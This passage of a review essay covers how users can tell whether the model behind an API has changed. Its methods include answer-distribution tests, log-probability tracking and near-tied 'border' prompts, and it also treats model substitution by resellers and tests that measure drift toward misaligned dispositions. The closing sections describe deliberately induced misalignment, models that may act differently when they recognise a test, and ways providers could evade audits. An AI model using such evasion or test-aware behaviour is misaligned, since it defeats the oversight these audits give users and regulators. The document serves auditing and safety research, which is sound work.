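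Another position is that the term is sound but that using it requires access to the corpus. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give a definition that allows for training in several stages. An input $x$ is out-of-distribution for stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

$$p_k(x) < \tau_k$$

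for some chosen threshold $\tau_k$. A programming request in an odd format might be normal for pretraining but unlike anything in post-training. The model may then have the knowledge to answer but fail to follow the instruction, which calls for a different remedy. Wang and colleagues call a stage's data fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable if there is no sample. For closed models, the pretraining data is usually in one of the last two groups.

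Researchers who hold this view tend to work with models they train themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tests it on stories with typos added. Typos are almost certainly out-of-distribution for this model, but it is a toy model.

*OODBench* (2026) tries to extend such claims to closed models. It measures how much its images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models, and concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of open models. It uses this as evidence that the images are unfamiliar to closed models too. But the confidence figure applies only to models that resemble a random sample of open models, and models from companies that buy and license private data probably don't.

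On this view, the accountancy firm can say only that if the new tax rules were missing from every stage of training, the drop is a failure on unseen material. The dates make it plausible that the rules were missing, but the firm can't confirm it.

Even full access to the training data would solve only part of the problem. A definition based on the probability of the input misses concept shift, so a question about the new tax rule would count as familiar if the wording were the same as before. Checking whether a word was in the corpus isn't enough either, since the models in *LongTail-Swap* hadn't learned the rare words well even though the corpus contained them.

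The remaining position is to drop the term and instead state how the cases differ from ordinary ones, such as by rarity, date or changed rules, and how often the model fails on each group. If the accountancy firm asked 400 questions of each kind, it could report that the error rate is 20 points higher on rules that changed last month, with a 95% margin of about 5.4 points. This claim is true whatever the training corpus contains, and the firm's clients can understand it.

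It does not explain why the model fails, but the firm can investigate without seeing any training data by putting the text of the new rule in the prompt, as *Witness* did with its rule cards. If accuracy rises to 90%, the model lacked the information, and a search tool would probably fix the problem. If it stays at 70%, the new rules may be harder to apply, and the firm could check whether its own accountants also find them harder. Wang and colleagues argue for products that detect when they are handling an input badly and then look something up, use a tool or pass the case to a person. Such products also need signs of trouble rather than knowledge of the training data.

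Separate failure rates are also useful when the mix of questions changes. If a tenth of clients' questions concern new rules, the overall error rate is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 30 = 12\%$. If usage drift raises that share to 40%, the firm can expect $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 30 = 18\%$ without running another test, as long as the questions within each group stay similar.

A single average hides all this. If questions on new rules made up 1% of a benchmark and the model went from answering 70% of them correctly to none, the overall score would fall by only 0.7 points. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise argues that failures on rare knowledge persist even though average performance has improved with scale, and that the usual tests obscure them.

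For closed models, replacing the term is the most defensible of the three choices, because only it lets an outsider make a precise claim and check it. Its main weakness is that it covers only the groups someone thought to name. A model can do well on rare languages, recent laws and altered puzzles and still fail on something nobody tested, so good results on any list of groups don't support the general claim that a model generalises. Experiments on open corpora, like the one with drawings, can suggest which groups to test.

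## Whether a user can detect that the model behind an interface has changed

A failure rate describes the model that someone tested. If the accountancy firm's provider alters or replaces that model, the firm's error rates may no longer hold, and the firm can't inspect the model to find out. Customers, researchers and regulators outside the provider can only send requests and study the answers.

### The dispute over prime numbers

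In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the final version of their study, the model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. An earlier version of the study, which went viral as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse, had used 500 test numbers, all of them prime.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test like this can't measure skill. They gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "composite". On a test of primes alone, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. A switch from one answer to the other therefore looks like a collapse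 in skill, even though neither model can recognise a prime.

The 84% figure is harder to dismiss, because a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. The March version was probably doing more than that. The choice of numbers may again explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor under 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 19 in 20 composites in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, have a factor under 30, so a test with ordinary composites is much easier.

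Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the drop to the June version's tendency to skip the written steps the prompt asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this too but doubted it mattered. In one March transcript, the model listed every divisor it needed to check and then declared the number prime without dividing by any of them.

The study's coding test had a similar problem. It checked whether an answer ran as a program exactly as written, and the June version had started adding text around its code. Software that ran the answers directly would have broken, but a person could have copied the code and used it.

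Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed and that nobody had shown a loss of capability. The evidence supports both conclusions. They also say that this is little help to a customer whose prompts have stopped working.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The two versions of GPT-4 had different labels. When a model may have changed under the same name, a user can test whether its answers still come from the same distribution, instead of whether they are right. The user sends a fixed set of prompts several times, stores the answers, and repeats this later. Even an unchanged model varies its answers, so the user needs a two-sample test, which checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

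Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test on maximum mean discrepancy, which drift monitors also use to compare two windows of data. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Suppose two old answers to a prompt match at 40% of positions on average, two new ones at 44%, and an old and a new one at 30%. The discrepancy is then

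$$0.40 + 0.44 - 2 \times 0.30 = 0.24$$

Shuffling the answers between the sets then shows whether chance could explain this value.

With 25 prompts, ten 50-token answers to each, and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. The alterations were watermarking, which leaves a statistical mark in the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation, from 32 bits to 16.

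When a model's weights are public, the user can run them to get reference answers to compare with the interface's. Gao and colleagues did this for four of Meta's Llama models, comparing them with 31 endpoints in summer 2024 (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights run at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit on a single set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

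For a closed model, the user can compare new answers only with the service's own earlier ones. The test can then detect a change since the earlier answers were collected, but not whether the service was already running an altered model at that time.

### A single token and its probabilities

Hourly checks with 50-token answers are expensive. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry far more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output.

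Rounding errors make the returned values vary slightly even when the model is the same, so the method averages each token's log probability over several requests. Its statistic is the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

If three candidate tokens averaged −0.40, −1.50 and −2.80 last week and average −0.46, −1.44 and −2.86 now, $S$ is 0.06. Shuffling the requests between the two weeks and recomputing $S$ shows whether 0.06 is more than the usual variation.

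Log probability tracking can detect a change from one token, even if the change was made for an unrelated purpose, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model. In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. Its overall AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.

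All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. Access is a more serious limitation, since only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

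Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get close to this sensitivity without log probabilities. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

A model gives each token a score $z$, and the temperature $T$ controls how much the higher score is favoured. With two leading tokens A and B,

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_\text{A} - z_\text{B})/T}}$$

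Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, that both score 10, so each appears half the time. An update then raises A's score to 10.01. At a temperature of 1, A's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a user would need about 630,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the score difference divided by the temperature is 10, so A's share rises to 99.995% and a few answers are enough.

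The same update would go unnoticed on an ordinary prompt. If A scored 10 and B scored 8, the model would output A every time at low temperature, both before and after the update. More generally, the paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change in the weights grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and vanishes if they aren't.

Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and variation between runs make near-ties behave like exact ones. To find border inputs, the researchers send each of thousands of very short prompts three times at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. A prompt with an even two-way tie passes this check 75% of the time.

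To monitor a service, the method collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, then three new answers to each at every check. For each prompt, it computes the total variation distance, which for two tokens is the change in one token's share. If A's share was 50%, the distance is 0.5 when all three new answers are A and about 0.17 when two are. An unchanged model gives three identical answers to an evenly tied prompt a quarter of the time, so identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. This would happen with all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

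On small open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 live endpoints.

Those endpoints were all cheap, at no more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models. The method also requires the first word the model generates, which for a reasoning model is part of its reasoning. The search failed on two endpoints because they hid their reasoning, and many leading models hide theirs too.

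### What monitoring of live services found

| Method | What the user needs | Yearly cost of hourly checks | Results on live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text of the answers | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 37 changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border inputs | First word generated | $2.20 | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |

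To limit false alarms from hourly checks, the log probability study counted a change only when the statistic was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, rather than using a sequential test. By this strict standard, an endpoint changed 0.86 times a year on average. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, whose users might have expected the weights to stay the same.

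These changes are hard to confirm. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. On another provider's endpoint, the tokens' text had changed but their probabilities hadn't, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

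The border-input study has one clearly confirmed detection. In January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. The company had announced the change, but as Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, a program that used the old name would have kept running on the new model.

### Substituted models and evasion

A reseller can profit by advertising an expensive model and serving a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37%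 through the three services they tested.

A gap like that shows that the services didn't deliver what Google delivers, but the cause could be a fault in a reseller's software rather than a substituted model. To look for evidence of substitution, Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed this test. The researchers treat a match with another model as support for substitution, not proof.

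*KBF* (2026) fingerprints models using questions at the edge of their knowledge. In its tests, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged services, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

None of these tests was designed for a provider that tries to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could do so, most simply by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Maximum mean discrepancy is a squared distance, so if a share $q$ of requests goes to the cheaper model, the discrepancy shrinks to $q^2$ of its full size. If one request in ten goes to the cheaper model, the discrepancy is 1% of its full size.

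*API-TAIL* (2026) examines answers one at a time. It measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, then adjusts for harmless differences, such as a different temperature, that shift all the answers together. It counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. This can reveal a few answers from another model even when the average has barely changed. But the auditor needs to be able to compute those probabilities, which is much easier for a model with public weights.

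A provider could also recognise the test and answer it from the old model or from stored results. A one-letter prompt sent every hour with a request for one token looks nothing like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise. It sends each question only once and checks where the answer ranks among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the provider is serving the same model, every rank is equally likely.

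Providers can block a test without recognising it, by withholding log probabilities or refusing requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. It may have made this change for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

These methods are therefore good at detecting accidental or careless changes to the model. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, no software test that works for all models can reliably catch a provider determined to hide a change.

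### What a pinned version guarantees

Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name such as gpt-4o. The provider can point the general name at newer versions, which can behave very differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through a general name. In two months, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A dated name should prevent this kind of change for as long as the provider keeps that version available.

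Even when a user requests a model by a dated name, other things that affect the answers can change. With some requests, OpenAI returns a code called `system_fingerprint`, which it says identifies the configuration that produced the answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. The four dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code came with more than 18.8% of any name's answers.

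An auditor therefore can't use the code to prove that a model is the same one they tested. A new code is also weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed, because OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what the code covers, and the change may be only in hardware. Log probability tracking found no change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 2025, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which returned 129 different codes the following spring. The periods don't overlap, but the most likely explanation is that most of the differences behind these codes hardly affect the output. The exceptions can do harm. In 2025, Anthropic's serving bugs made Claude's answers worse while the model's name stayed the same. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated, and its newer API doesn't return it.

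A provider could offer a stronger guarantee by running the model on hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and software. A regulator could then check that the model in use is the one it approved, without seeing the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis note that this would be expensive at commercial scale and would require the provider's cooperation. The check would also flag every harmless software update.

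### From "something changed" to "it got worse"

A very sensitive test flags changes that no customer would notice. Gao and colleagues found that their discrepancy measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. A user whose test flags a change still needs to know whether the model has become worse at the task or less safe.

Kaplan measures changes in what he calls disposition, meaning tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or turning down power that a task doesn't need. He treats the test like a laboratory scale, which has to give the same reading twice for one object and the right reading for known weights. To test self-interest, for example, he uses 30 questions, each worded six ways. A judge model classifies each answer as acceptable or unacceptable.

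The first check is a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of 40 models, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge.

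Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the smallest change that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about three points for a model that nearly always gave acceptable answers and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Many published results fall well short of this standard. A study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

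To study models with known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table shows how many percentage points its share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell.

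| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Without reasoning | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers passed. Kaplan reports that any change was probably smaller than three points. This bound is much more informative than "not significant", but it holds only for the setting he tested. The same weights did 30 points worse with reasoning off.

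A small amount of reasoning masked most of the shift. In a separate run on the 75% model, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and five points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning was acceptable about as often as the answers, so the model wasn't reasoning its way to a bad conclusion and then giving a good answer.

Kaplan suggests that reasoning may let the original safety training reassert itself. Another possibility is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. If that is the main cause, reasoning might mask a change much less when the developer's training examples include reasoning. Kaplan didn't test this, and he didn't test closed models or providers' own updates. His questions also looked like test questions, so they could fail to detect a change in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a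 test.

A customer can use log probability tracking or border inputs to decide when to run Kaplan's more expensive test. Either of the first two methods can run every hour for at most a few dollars a year, but would probably flag fine-tuning on correct medical advice as readily as fine-tuning on harmful advice. Kaplan's test can distinguish these cases, but it takes hundreds of answers, and someone has to decide in advance which tendencies to measure. In his preliminary run, an average over seven tendencies showed no clear change, although self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. With a reasoning model, the customer should run Kaplan's test with reasoning both on and off, if the provider offers that setting.
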